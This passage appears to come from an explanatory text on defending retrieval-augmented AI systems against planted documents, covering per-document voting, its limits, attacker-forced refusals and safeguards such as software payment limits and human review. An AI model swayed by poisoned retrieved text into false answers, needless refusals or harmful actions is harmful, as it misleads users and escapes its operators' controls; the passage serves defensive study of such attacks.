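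One tested defence uses this fact. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang and colleagues (2024) have the model answer from each document separately and then combine the answers, which limits each document's influence. Under certain conditions, they can prove that a small number of planted documents can't produce a wrong result. For example, the right date wins the vote if seven of ten documents give it and one gives a false date, but the false date wins if two documents give it and only one gives the right date. The method also needs a model call for each document and suits questions that a single document can answer. Zou and colleagues tested simpler defences, such as filtering out suspicious text and rewording the question, and found them insufficient.

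Measuring uncertainty with and without the documents, as described earlier, might help against forced refusals, but it was tested with irrelevant documents rather than hostile ones. A sudden rise in refusals on one topic is a reason to check what the search returned.

Confidence should therefore never be the only safeguard against a harmful action. A payment limit enforced in software holds even if an attacker has raised the model's confidence to 99.9%. Two other safeguards that don't depend on the model's confidence are restricting who can add documents to the collection and sending disputed questions to a person who can consult other sources.
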